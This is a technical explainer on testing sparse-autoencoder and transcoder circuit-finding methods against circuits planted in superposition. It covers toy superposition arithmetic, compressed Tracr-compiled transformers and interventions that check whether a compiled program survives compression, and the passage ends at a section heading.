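# Testing sparse-autoencoder and transcoder circuit methods on circuits planted in superposition

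## What is a planted circuit, and what does superposition change?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations, and much of the work is a search for circuits. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are components of the network or variables that the network represents, and its edges show how information flows between them.

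When researchers run a circuit-finding method on a language model, they can't check the resulting graph against the true mechanism, because the weights came from training and no one has a written record of how they work. Researchers instead use indirect checks, such as whether the nodes make sense to a reader or whether deleting a node changes the output in the expected direction, but a wrong graph can pass both.

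A planted circuit is a mechanism that researchers deliberately build or train into a network, so that they know the right answer before they run any method on it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) argued in *Tracr* that the lack of ground-truth explanations holds the field back, and wrote a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a working network. The program is then the planted circuit. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network in which each layer's output is, by construction, a sum of known vectors, one per active neuron, so researchers can measure how close a method's learned vectors come to the true ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small Boolean model with a known circuit to show that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, an error that comparing outputs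 would have missed.

A known mechanism does not by itself make a test hard, though. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own perpendicular slice of the network's working space. Language models probably don't separate variables this way, and researchers developed the methods examined in later sections because they believe the variables share space. We therefore need to check whether the variables in each planted model share space too.

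### The parts of a transformer, and the variables in it

Most of the planted models are small transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds to it, in two steps:

x′ = x + Attn(x), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes weights over token positions and uses them to move information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and computes MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function. In the simplest case σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each row of W₁, together with the nonlinearity that follows it, is a neuron.

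The variables that the network represents with these physical parts are its features, a term that is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last without committing to it. Barez and colleagues require a structure in the network's activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the network handles it. A planted model avoids most of this difficulty because its features are the variables that the designer put in.

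### Superposition and interference

The usual assumption is that each feature has a direction in the space of activations. With d features whose values are f₁ to f_d and whose directions are w₁ to w_d, the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

A space of m dimensions has room for m mutually perpendicular directions and no more. As Elhage and colleagues point out, it has room for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions, and so lets their directions overlap, holds them in superposition. The price shows up on reading. Taking the dot product of h with the direction of feature i gives

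wᵢ·h = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all j other than i

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference, the unwanted contribution of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ. No arrangement of the directions can remove it altogether. For d directions of unit length in m dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair in both orders (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). For five features in a plane, the squared overlaps therefore total at least 7.5.

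Any large set of vectors in a small space overlaps, so overlap alone is too weak a criterion for superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a recoverability condition, which requires that a single decoder can reconstruct every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance. The paper measures recovery with R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the average.

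The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let f₁ and f₂ be independent, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, and store them as h = f₁ − f₂. The two directions are +1 and −1, which overlap as much as directions can. To read the features back, use ReLU(h) for the first and ReLU(−h) for the second:

| f₁ | f₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
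| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reader is correct on three rows. In the last row, both features are active but cancel, so h is 0 and the reader marks both as absent. No other reader of h could tell the two cases apart, because h is also 0 when both features are absent.

How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Both features are active with probability p², so each has a mean squared error of p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), which gives

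R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

That is about 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become sparser. Using the whole dimension for f₁ and always guessing 0 for f₂ would give a total error of p. The shared scheme's total error is 2p², which is lower whenever p is below one half.

A linear reader, which can only scale h and add a constant, does much worse. Its best R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h, which is 1/2 for every p because f₁ and f₂ contribute equal variance to h. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, which gives p − 1/2 instead of 0 when only f₂ is active. The ReLU removes this kind of negative interference. For dense features, with p above 1/3, the linear reader does better than the ReLU. A linear probe's low score is therefore poor evidence that a feature is missing from a layer.

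Networks learn this arrangement in training. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the networks represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented the four most important ones as two opposed pairs, as described above. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

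These results are for independent features, and correlated features can behave differently. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on which words occur in passages of text, and found that interference between related words can help reconstruction. For example, an active "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas", which often occurs in the same passage. Where correlations are strong enough, a purely linear readout can recover features that overlap. So two planted models with the same number of features per dimension can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on which features the designer lets occur together.

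### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes superposition as one hypothesised cause of such neurons. Another is a plain rotation of the features relative to the neuron axes, so polysemantic neurons don't necessarily indicate superposition, though people often treat them as a sign of it.

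Now suppose there are two features and two neurons, with one feature per neuron. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, the first neuron carries (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons are now polysemantic, because each responds to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular. Adding the two neurons' values and dividing by √2 gives f₁ exactly on every input, with no interference and no need for a ReLU. Up to scale, the first neuron carries the same f₁ − f₂ as in the one-dimensional example, but here the second neuron supplies the missing information.

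Elhage and colleagues observe that nothing in the architecture ties features to the coordinates of the residual stream. Applying any invertible linear map to the residual stream and undoing it in the weights that follow gives a model that behaves identically. The coordinates will therefore usually look polysemantic, whether or not there is any superposition. A planted model with scrambled coordinates but no superposition tests only whether a method can undo a change of basis, which is much easier than recovering features from superposition.

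In an intermediate case, two features lie along directions 60 degrees apart in a plane. The directions overlap, so reading along either one also picks up the other feature. A linear reader with suitably corrected directions can still separate the features perfectly, because there are only two of them in two dimensions. The loss of information in the table above requires more features than dimensions.

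### Why heads and neurons stop working as nodes

In older circuit analysis, the nodes of the graph are attention heads and MLPs. Barez and colleagues describe the aim as finding a minimal set of components that suffices to reproduce a behaviour. Such a graph is informative if each component has one function.

Suppose instead that one later computation uses f₁, another uses f₂, and both features are represented in the single dimension h. For both behaviours, a graph over components shows information passing through h, and deleting h breaks both. Each graph is correct, but neither shows whether its computation depends on f₁ or f₂. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that the problem affects attention heads as well as neurons, since a head may perform different functions depending on the input.

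Analysing individual neurons avoids this vagueness, but a circuit can involve a great many of them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that an interpretable direction typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing one direction to another through an MLP may mean following more neurons than anyone can. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison by Marks and colleagues on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, in which about 100 learned units explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained half of it. The comparison somewhat overstates the learned units' advantage, because their circuits also relied on an uninterpreted remainder, and removing part of it severely disrupted the model.

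### The methods under test

All the methods below try to replace shared components with a longer list of units that are rarely active. Dunefsky and colleagues call these learned units "features", but "latents" is safer because the question is whether a learned unit matches a feature.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector h, computes a long list z of latents from it, and rebuilds h from them:

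z = ReLU(E h + b), ĥ = D z + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity so that only a few latents are active on any one input. λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, and so is a guess at a feature's direction. The researcher chooses the number of latents, which may differ greatly from the number of features. Later versions change the activation function or how training enforces sparsity, but have the same aim.

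The two-feature example shows that this loss can fail to detect incorrect latents. An SAE with two latents can learn z₁ = ReLU(h) and z₂ = ReLU(−h), with decoder directions +1 and −1. It reconstructs h perfectly on all four rows of the table, apart from a little shrinkage from the penalty. But both latents are zero in the row where both features are active, so they are wrong on a fraction p² of inputs.

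A transcoder has the same shape and a different target. It reads the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

TC(x) = D ReLU(E x + b) + c

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

Where an SAE describes what is in a layer, a transcoder stands in for what the layer does. The gain for circuit analysis is a simple formula for connections. Because the residual stream adds up everything that layers write, the direct contribution of latent i to a latent j in a later layer is

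zᵢ × (Dᵢ · Eⱼ)

where Dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes and Eⱼ the direction that latent j reads. Only zᵢ depends on the input. The dot product is a virtual weight, a connection strength fixed once training ends. Between two SAE latents on either side of an MLP there is no such constant, since the path runs through the MLP's own neurons, and the strength of the link changes from one input to the next.

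*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder latents are near copies of single neurons, and that the remaining latents add nothing to the explanation of the model's local behaviour. Its conclusion casts doubt on whether such methods can resolve superposition among the neurons of one layer at all. In a language model, this result could mean either that neurons are the right units or that better units exist and the transcoder failed to find them. A planted model can distinguish between these explanations because its designer knows what the units are.

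Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) let one latent write to many layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained them on language models at the AI company Anthropic. The latents of layer ℓ read the residual stream x(ℓ) there, and the prediction for the MLP output y(ℓ) adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

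JumpReLU is a ReLU with a threshold, below which the latent stays at zero. Training minimises the errors of all layers at once, plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(k ‖Dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

The second sum runs over every latent in every layer, Dᵢ stands for everything latent i writes to any layer, and k is a constant the researcher chooses. Because tanh levels off, a very active latent is penalized barely more than a moderately active one, so the penalty approximates a count of active latents.

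Replacing every MLP's output with the CLT's prediction gives a replacement model, which on its own only roughly copies the original. With the largest CLT for an 18-layer model, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had limited these to prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, they build a local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the original model's values for that prompt. They also add an error term, y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ), to each layer at each token position, which is the difference between the MLP's actual output and the CLT's prediction.

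After that correction, the local model's output exactly matches the original's. This match is not evidence for the local model, since the error terms would force it even with an untrained transcoder. A better test is to perturb both models in the same way and compare their responses. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree to which the responses match mechanistic faithfulness. One layer after a perturbation, they measured a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the responses and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

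An attribution graph is a drawing of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from node s to node t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) adds up all the linear paths from s to t, both straight along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. Freezing makes everything between latents linear, so the incoming edges of a latent sum to its input before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and a trail that reaches one ends there. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Two omissions come with the design. The graph shows what a head moved from one token to another but not why the head attended there, and it leaves out latents that some other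 latent kept silent, even where their silence decided the answer.

### Directions, activity and connections

A method tested on a planted circuit can be right or wrong about three things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

The feature directions are the most common target. A researcher checks whether each latent's decoder vector closely matches one of the true directions. Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about features on six levels, call this identification. They distinguish it from accessibility, which means that some decoder can read a feature's value, even if the directions that generated the values remain undetermined.

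Activity means when each feature is present and how strongly. The SAE on h = f₁ − f₂ recovered both directions exactly but missed every input on which the features occurred together. With p = 0.01, these are one in 10,000 of all inputs, but one in 100 of the inputs that contain f₁. If the planted circuit computes "f₁ and f₂", they are the only inputs on which its output should be true.

Connections between features can be wrong even when the features' directions and activity are exactly right. Suppose that in the planted circuit, A switches on B, and B switches on C. A replacement with one latent per feature might instead connect A directly to both B and C. On every ordinary input, its latents would match the planted features' activity, and its output would be identical. Only an intervention shows the difference. Setting B to zero turns C off in the planted network but leaves it on in the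 replacement.

Superposition also creates a problem specific to connections. A virtual weight is a dot product between two directions, and overlapping directions have nonzero dot products whether or not the circuit uses the connection. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem in their 18-layer model. One latent promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connect it to latents with no clear relation to games.

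## How is a compiled transformer compressed, and does its program survive?

The simplest way to get a known circuit with overlapping features is to shrink the residual stream of a network whose features don't overlap. Lindner and colleagues did this to transformers they had compiled with Tracr. The smaller network is useful as a planted circuit only if it still runs the original program. Of the two programs they examined closely, one seems to have changed during compression.

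### From a program to weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 so that each instruction has a counterpart in a transformer. A RASP variable holds a value at each token position. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, and Tracr turns it into an MLP. Two instructions move information between positions, and Tracr turns the pair into an attention head. "Select" compares positions in pairs and marks those that meet a condition, and "aggregate" averages a variable over the marked positions.

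The main example, frac_prevs, computes what fraction of the tokens up to each position are the letter x. It first sets a variable called is_x to 1 wherever the token is x. Then, for each position, it marks that position and all earlier ones, and averages is_x over them:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr traces the program into a graph of operations and lists every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. It builds each operation from a library of hand-engineered blocks, assigns the blocks to layers and assembles the weight matrices. A categorical variable gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others (a one-hot code). A numerical variable gets a single dimension, which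 holds its value. An MLP that maps one categorical variable to another is a lookup table. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 before the softmax, so the selected positions share the attention almost equally and the rest get almost none.

Each variable has its own dimensions in every layer, including layers that never use it. As *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) points out, this requires knowing each variable's possible values in advance. The frac_prevs program needs 14 dimensions in total. Twelve hold the input (the token identities, the positions and a few special entries such as a constant 1), and the variables is_x and frac_prevs take one each.

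The variables also line up with the coordinate axes, so anyone can read them directly from the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports perfect scores on four uncompressed Tracr models, but these scores are therefore no evidence that a method can resolve superposition.

### One matrix at every read and write

Let D be the width of the compiled residual stream and d the smaller width. Lindner and colleagues learn one compression matrix W with D rows and d columns. They treat activations as row vectors. A layer that would have written the vector v to the stream now writes vW, and a layer that would have read the full stream now reads rWᵀ, where r is the compressed stream. If g stands for any attention or MLP step, the update is

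r′ = r + g(rWᵀ)W

The steps g keep exactly the weights that Tracr gave them. Training changes only W, and the same W serves every layer. It minimises the average over inputs of L_out + L_layer, where

L_out = loss(f(x), f̂(x))

L_layer = Σ ‖hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x)‖², summed over layers i

Here f and f̂ are the outputs of the original and compressed models, and hᵢ and ĥᵢ are their output vectors at layer i. L_out is a cross-entropy for categorical outputs and a squared error for numerical ones. L_out and L_layer have equal weight, although Lindner and colleagues found that other weightings gave similar results. L_layer is meant to make the compressed model follow the same program as the original. Without it, training could find a W that gives the right answer through any computation the frozen layers allow.

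Row i of W, wᵢ, is the direction that represents compiled dimension i in the smaller space. If the stream should hold the values x, so that r = xW, a layer that reads dimension i gets xᵢ scaled by ‖wᵢ‖², plus interference from overlapping directions. The D×D matrix WWᵀ contains all the overlaps. The paper's figure labels this matrix WᵀW, but for a W of the stated shape that product is d×d and has no entries for individual features. The diagonal of WWᵀ shows how strongly W retains each compiled dimension, and the other entries show which dimensions overlap. Since the rank of WWᵀ is at most d, it can't equal the identity matrix, so some dimensions must be weakened or overlap.

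A small case shows what this does to a frozen layer. Take three compiled dimensions and give them the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in a plane. Then

| WWᵀ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

When only the third feature is active, the layer receives (0, −1, 1) instead of (0, 0, 1). A neuron that computes ReLU(x₂) outputs 0 either way, so the error doesn't affect it. A neuron that computes ReLU(1 − x₂), to signal that the second feature is absent, outputs 2 instead of 1. The amount of overlap a compiled program can tolerate therefore depends on what its frozen layers do with their inputs.

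### What W keeps of frac_prevs

Lindner and colleagues compressed frac_prevs from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance, but performance started to drop below 6. Each run took 300,000 training steps and between one and four hours on two CPU cores, so repeating a run takes little compute.

Lindner and colleagues examined a model with d = 8 to see what W had learned. The input entry for the token x and the variables is_x and frac_prevs mostly had their own dimensions. The entries for the tokens a, b and c were gone, which makes sense because the program only checks whether a token is x. The directions for the position entries were not perpendicular to each other. The researchers connect this with the earlier toy-model results, because the position entries are sparse and no two are ever active together.

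They also compressed the stream with principal component analysis (PCA), keeping the first eight components. PCA keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, whether or not any layer uses them. Unlike the learned W, it didn't single out the variables the program needs.

W also gave is_x and the input entry for x partly shared directions. After the first MLP, these two carry the same information and are always active together, so an SAE could reasonably merge them into one latent. Positions 1 and 2 also overlap, but they are separate features, and a good SAE should have a latent for each. An SAE also shouldn't be penalised for having no latent for the token a, because the compressed stream no longer contains it. The answer key for a compressed model therefore has to depend on W as well as the program.

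### The changed code in sort_unique

The second program, sort_unique, sorts a sequence of distinct numbers. For each token, it counts the smaller tokens in the sequence. This count, target_pos, is the token's sorted position, counting from zero. For the sequence 3, 1, 2, the target positions are 2, 0 and 1. An attention head then moves each token to its target position by matching target_pos against the position codes.

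To count the w matching tokens, a head attends equally to them and to a marker at the start of the sequence. Only the marker contributes to the head's output, so the output is 1/(1 + w). The next MLP recovers w from this value and writes it as a one-hot code.

After compression the model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original stayed at about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to target_pos. The compiled model encodes target_pos as a one-hot vector, with one dimension for each possible position. The compressed model seemed to represent the position as a number in a single dimension.

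This reading is based on average layer outputs, and it can't be the complete mechanism. Attention scores are linear in what a head reads from the token it might attend to. If the tokens differed only in a single number a, a token's score for a given output position would be α + βa, which is always highest for the largest or smallest a. Such a head could fill the first and last places of a sorted list but not the ones in between. The compressed model does sort correctly, so its head must also use something that isn't in the program, perhaps interference from the token codes.

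This makes the compiler's labels a less reliable answer key for testing circuit methods. An SAE might find one latent whose strength grows with the target position. If the numerical reading is right, that latent describes the compressed model correctly, but a score based on the labels would penalize the SAE for missing several one-hot features. A method that produced one latent per position would get a perfect score for features that the network no longer uses. The key's coarser claims may well still hold. The first head and MLP probably still compute something that stands for target_pos, and the second head still uses it. But the labels fail at the level of individual features, which are what SAEs and transcoders aim to find.

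Lindner and colleagues concede that the compiler's annotations are no longer an exact ground truth after compression. Later work sometimes omits this caveat. *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), which trains networks to recover RASP programs from transformer weights, describes compressed models as performing exactly the same computation as the originals, but this is doubtful for sort_unique.

### How far can compression go?

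In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to two compiled programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that sorts it. The vocabulary had five tokens, and sequences had at most five positions. They passed activations through ReLU(WᵀWx). Here x is a column vector and W has the transposed shape, so WᵀW is now the full table of feature overlaps. The added ReLU removes negative interference. In the three-feature example above, it corrects the faulty reading (0, −1, 1) to (0, 0, 1).

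Lindner and colleagues' W is linear, so it can merge with the weights on either side and leave an ordinary transformer of width d. A ReLU between the stream and the layer can't merge with the weights, so it remains as a step that standard transformers don't have. It also breaks the purely linear paths on which virtual weights depend.

To measure superposition, Bereska and colleagues trained an SAE with 100 latents on the final-layer activations of each compressed model that had reached perfect accuracy. They computed each latent's share pᵢ of the total latent activity and combined the shares into a count of effective features:

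F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k latents are equally active and the rest are silent, F equals k. Dividing F by the number of dimensions N gives ψ, and Bereska and colleagues define superposition as ψ above 1. The measure can detect superposition. On toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, its values computed from SAE activations had a correlation of 0.94 with those computed directly from the weights.

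It found no superposition in the compiled programs. The reversal model started with 45 dimensions and about 12 effective features, which gives a ψ of roughly 0.3. The count stayed near 12 as the dimensions shrank, until there was about one effective feature per dimension. Compressing further lowered the count in step with the dimensions, and the model's performance degraded and then collapsed. The sorting model followed the same pattern, starting from 10 effective features. ψ never went above 1 in either program. Transformers of matching architecture trained from scratch settled at the same counts, so Tracr's frozen layers can't be the only reason for the lack of superposition.

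This result is hard to reconcile with the overlapping position codes in frac_prevs. Bereska and colleagues think a lack of sparsity likely explains the result, because sequence operations need consistent activity across inputs. Lindner and colleagues, however, had attributed the overlap they saw to position codes being sparse.

The second description fits the one-hot parts of a compiled model better. With five equally common tokens, each token entry is inactive 80% of the time, and at that sparsity the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues already stored features in opposed pairs. The compiled case is even more favourable, because an opposed pair causes errors only when both features are active, and two values of the same variable never are. If token 1 is stored at +1 and token 2 at −1 along one dimension, the layer can use the added ReLU to read both values back without error. A variable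 with five values therefore needs only three dimensions, and the program runs exactly as before.

At least for the categorical variables, the scheme of Bereska and colleagues allows close to two features per dimension without losing accuracy. The collapse at one per dimension therefore looks more like a result of training than a limit set by the task. They weighted the layer-matching loss a hundred times more heavily than the output loss and stopped training once accuracy reached 100%, and either choice might have contributed to the collapse. Starting W from the paired arrangement would be an easy way to test this, as would using a larger vocabulary. With 50 tokens, each entry would be inactive 98% of the time, and if too little sparsity is the obstacle, ψ should rise above 1.

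The measure may also explain some of the disagreement. F is computed from an entropy, so it discounts features that are rarely or weakly active. Suppose an SAE perfectly finds three features that share a plane, and their shares of the activity are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Then F is about 1.9 and ψ about 0.95, so by the definition there is no superposition, even though three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular. F is also a total for the whole stream, so it could miss crowded position codes in one part if other dimensions are little used. F can also be too high, because an SAE may split one feature into several latents.

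Bereska and colleagues list most of these weaknesses and generally recommend comparing counts instead of reading them as absolute numbers. They make a cautious exception for this experiment because F followed N so closely, but they call the finding preliminary. I read it as good evidence that compressing a small compiled program doesn't reliably produce more features than dimensions, but weak evidence that compression can't do so.

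### What compression leaves untouched

W mixes only the residual stream. With row vectors, an MLP computes σ(xW₁)W₂ before compression and σ(rWᵀW₁)W₂W after it. Merging the matrices changes the input weights to WᵀW₁ and the output weights to W₂W, but the hidden layer keeps the same neurons. Each neuron still computes the function Tracr assigned it, with some interference added to its input. Attention heads also keep their functions. In frac_prevs, the second attention layer computes the average both before and after compression, and the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing in either model.

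Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, object to compressed Tracr models because linear compression leaves the model's structure unchanged, including components that were entirely zero. There can be a fair number of these idle components, because Tracr's rule of thumb for assigning operations to layers often produces more layers than the program needs, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

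The objection matters more for some methods than for others. An SAE on the compressed residual stream has to separate variables that overlap. A transcoder's task is much easier. Tracr builds a lookup table on two variables by giving the hidden layer a code for every pair of input values, so the right latents for that MLP are its neurons. A transcoder that copied the neurons one by one would get everything right, and the test would not show whether it can separate features that share neurons. The task is easier still for a method that works on whole heads and MLPs, because the compressed model has the same components as the program's graph.

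For the "natural" models, Baker starts with a randomly initialized transformer of the compressed size and trains all its weights, using the Tracr model as a teacher for each block's output. Neurons inside a block can then share work, so the program no longer fixes what any one neuron does. Gupta and colleagues instead train new transformers while swapping internal activations, which ties whole heads and MLPs to parts of the program.

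### Other ways to embed the variables

The mildest alternative to a shared, learned W is a rotation, which Lindner and colleagues suggest for anyone who only wants to hide the variables from plain view. A rotation R is a square matrix with RRᵀ = I, so every layer reads exactly what it read before. The program is certain to survive, but the features still don't overlap.

A fixed random embedding gives each of the D original dimensions a random unit direction in the smaller, d-dimensional space. Two such directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so k other active features of size 1 add noise of about √(k/d) to each reading. For a model like the reversal program, compressed from 45 dimensions to 12, three other active features would add noise of about 0.5. This is halfway between "absent" (0) and "present" (1), so the frozen lookup tables would often misread their inputs. Reducing the noise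 to 0.1 would take 300 dimensions, far more than the uncompressed model has. Random embeddings therefore make sense only for much larger programs, with thousands of variables of which a few are active at a time. Their advantage is that they involve no training that could rewrite the program, and if the noise is too great, the model's outputs are visibly wrong.

A designer could also choose the directions by hand. The opposed pairs described above, with a ReLU on every read, guarantee that the directions overlap and that the program survives. But they make the test easy, because a two-latent SAE fails only when both features are active, and that never happens here.

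Lindner and colleagues also considered using a different projection for each layer. They say this extra freedom may make the model more realistic but enforces the known computation less strictly. Separate projections also complicate the answer key. If layer 1 writes with W₁ and layer 3 reads with W₃, the relevant overlaps are in W₁W₃ᵀ, and each pair of writing and reading layers has its own table of overlaps. A feature then has one direction where a layer writes it and another where a later layer reads it, so scoring an SAE's directions requires specifying which one counts as correct.

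| Projection | Do features overlap? | Can the program change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | No | No |
| Fixed random W | Yes, by about 1/√d | Only through noise |
| Learned W, shared by all layers | Where training puts them together | Yes, W can drop, merge or recode variables |
| Learned W for each layer | Yes, differently for each pair of layers | Yes, with more freedom than a shared W |

### Checking that the program survived

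Output comparisons can be exhaustive for programs this small, since five tokens and five positions allow only 3,125 full-length sequences, but they can miss changes inside the program. sort_unique passed an output comparison almost perfectly even though one of its internal variables had changed.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) shows more cleanly that matching outputs do not establish a matching mechanism. Lžičař compiled two Tracr programs that check whether the previous token is a and the current token is b. One program computes the two conditions as separate variables and then combines them, while the other takes a more direct route. Their outputs agree at all 98 positions across the 30 possible inputs, which are the sequences of a's and b's up to length four.

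For each of four intermediate computations in these programs, Lžičař then removed the two directions that the compiler uses there and recorded how the output changed. Lžičař tested which pairs of directions could account for those changes on sequences held out from the fitting, when each direction could only be scaled separately. The compiler's pair accounted for them to within rounding error. Every other pair of named directions left a relative error of at least 0.67, and the best of 500 random pairs left between 0.009 and 0.058. At the final output, however, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's pair.

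The same intervention can therefore identify the right variables in the middle of a program but not at the end. Two things limit how far this applies to compressed models. Lžičař's models were uncompressed, so there was no interference to confuse the result. The test was also sensitive to its rules, and when the two directions in a pair could mix freely, it no longer distinguished the candidates in three of the four cases.

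Another option is to decode each variable separately at each layer and compare it with its value in the program. This is better than measuring the average similarity of the activations at each layer, which can stay high even when a whole variable is lost. If ten entries of equal size should be active and one is missing, the cosine similarity is still √0.9, or about 0.95. A low similarity isn't conclusive either, because it may come from variables that the program never needed.

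A model that closely matches a compiled model on familiar inputs may not match it on others. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained GPT-2-large so that a learned linear map would turn its residual stream into that of a compiled model, layer by layer. They didn't control or measure how much the injected variables overlap with what GPT-2 already represents. On ordinary test data, the injected programs were 99.2% accurate at counting the x's in a string and 99.9% accurate at checking whether several types of bracket balance, in any order. Adding noise to the directions that held the bracket program's final variables reduced accuracy more than adding noise to random directions, which suggests that the model was using those directions.

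Vergara-Browne and Soto then changed the inputs. When they replaced the letter y with z, which makes no difference to the compiled counting program, accuracy fell to 4.6%. On strings of only x's, which the compiled program also handles perfectly, accuracy was 21.9%. The bracket model, by contrast, scored 99.1% on inputs with an extra type of bracket that the compiled program can't process at all, so it was doing something other than running that program.

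Swapping variables would give the most direct evidence. In an interchange intervention, as Gupta and colleagues describe it, one runs a model on a base input but replaces the value of one internal variable with its value on a second, source input. If the compressed model still runs the program, its output should change as the compiled model's does under the same swap. Gupta and colleagues apply such swaps to whole heads and MLPs. In a compressed Tracr model, they should be applied to single variables, because the heads and MLPs kept their roles and the uncertainty is about what W did to the stream. W makes this simple, since adding w_v − w_u to the compressed stream just after a layer writes a categorical variable changes its value from u to v. Using values that occur naturally also keeps the interference at its normal level, whereas deleting a direction would disturb every feature that overlaps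 with it.

Certifying a program would require running these swaps for every variable, over all inputs if possible. It would also require swapping the part of the residual stream outside the variables' directions and confirming that the output stays the same. Otherwise, a model could pass even if a second mechanism computed part of the output.

For sort_unique, a slightly different intervention would settle whether the compressed model uses target_pos as a number. It would overwrite a token's target_pos code with the average of the codes for positions 1 and 3. In the compiled model, the token then competes for positions 1 and 3 but not 2. If the compressed model uses a number, the average is the code for 2, and the token should appear at position 2.

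## Can several known circuits be trained into the same components?

Compressing a compiled transformer leaves each neuron with the function Tracr assigned it. The alternative is to train an ordinary transformer from random weights, with a loss that penalizes both wrong answers and departures from a known causal graph. Gradient descent then determines how the computation is spread across neurons, so features can share them. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method as interchange intervention training (IIT). Two later projects used a stricter version to build planted circuits, and one put several circuits through the same MLP.

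### Swapping one value between two inputs

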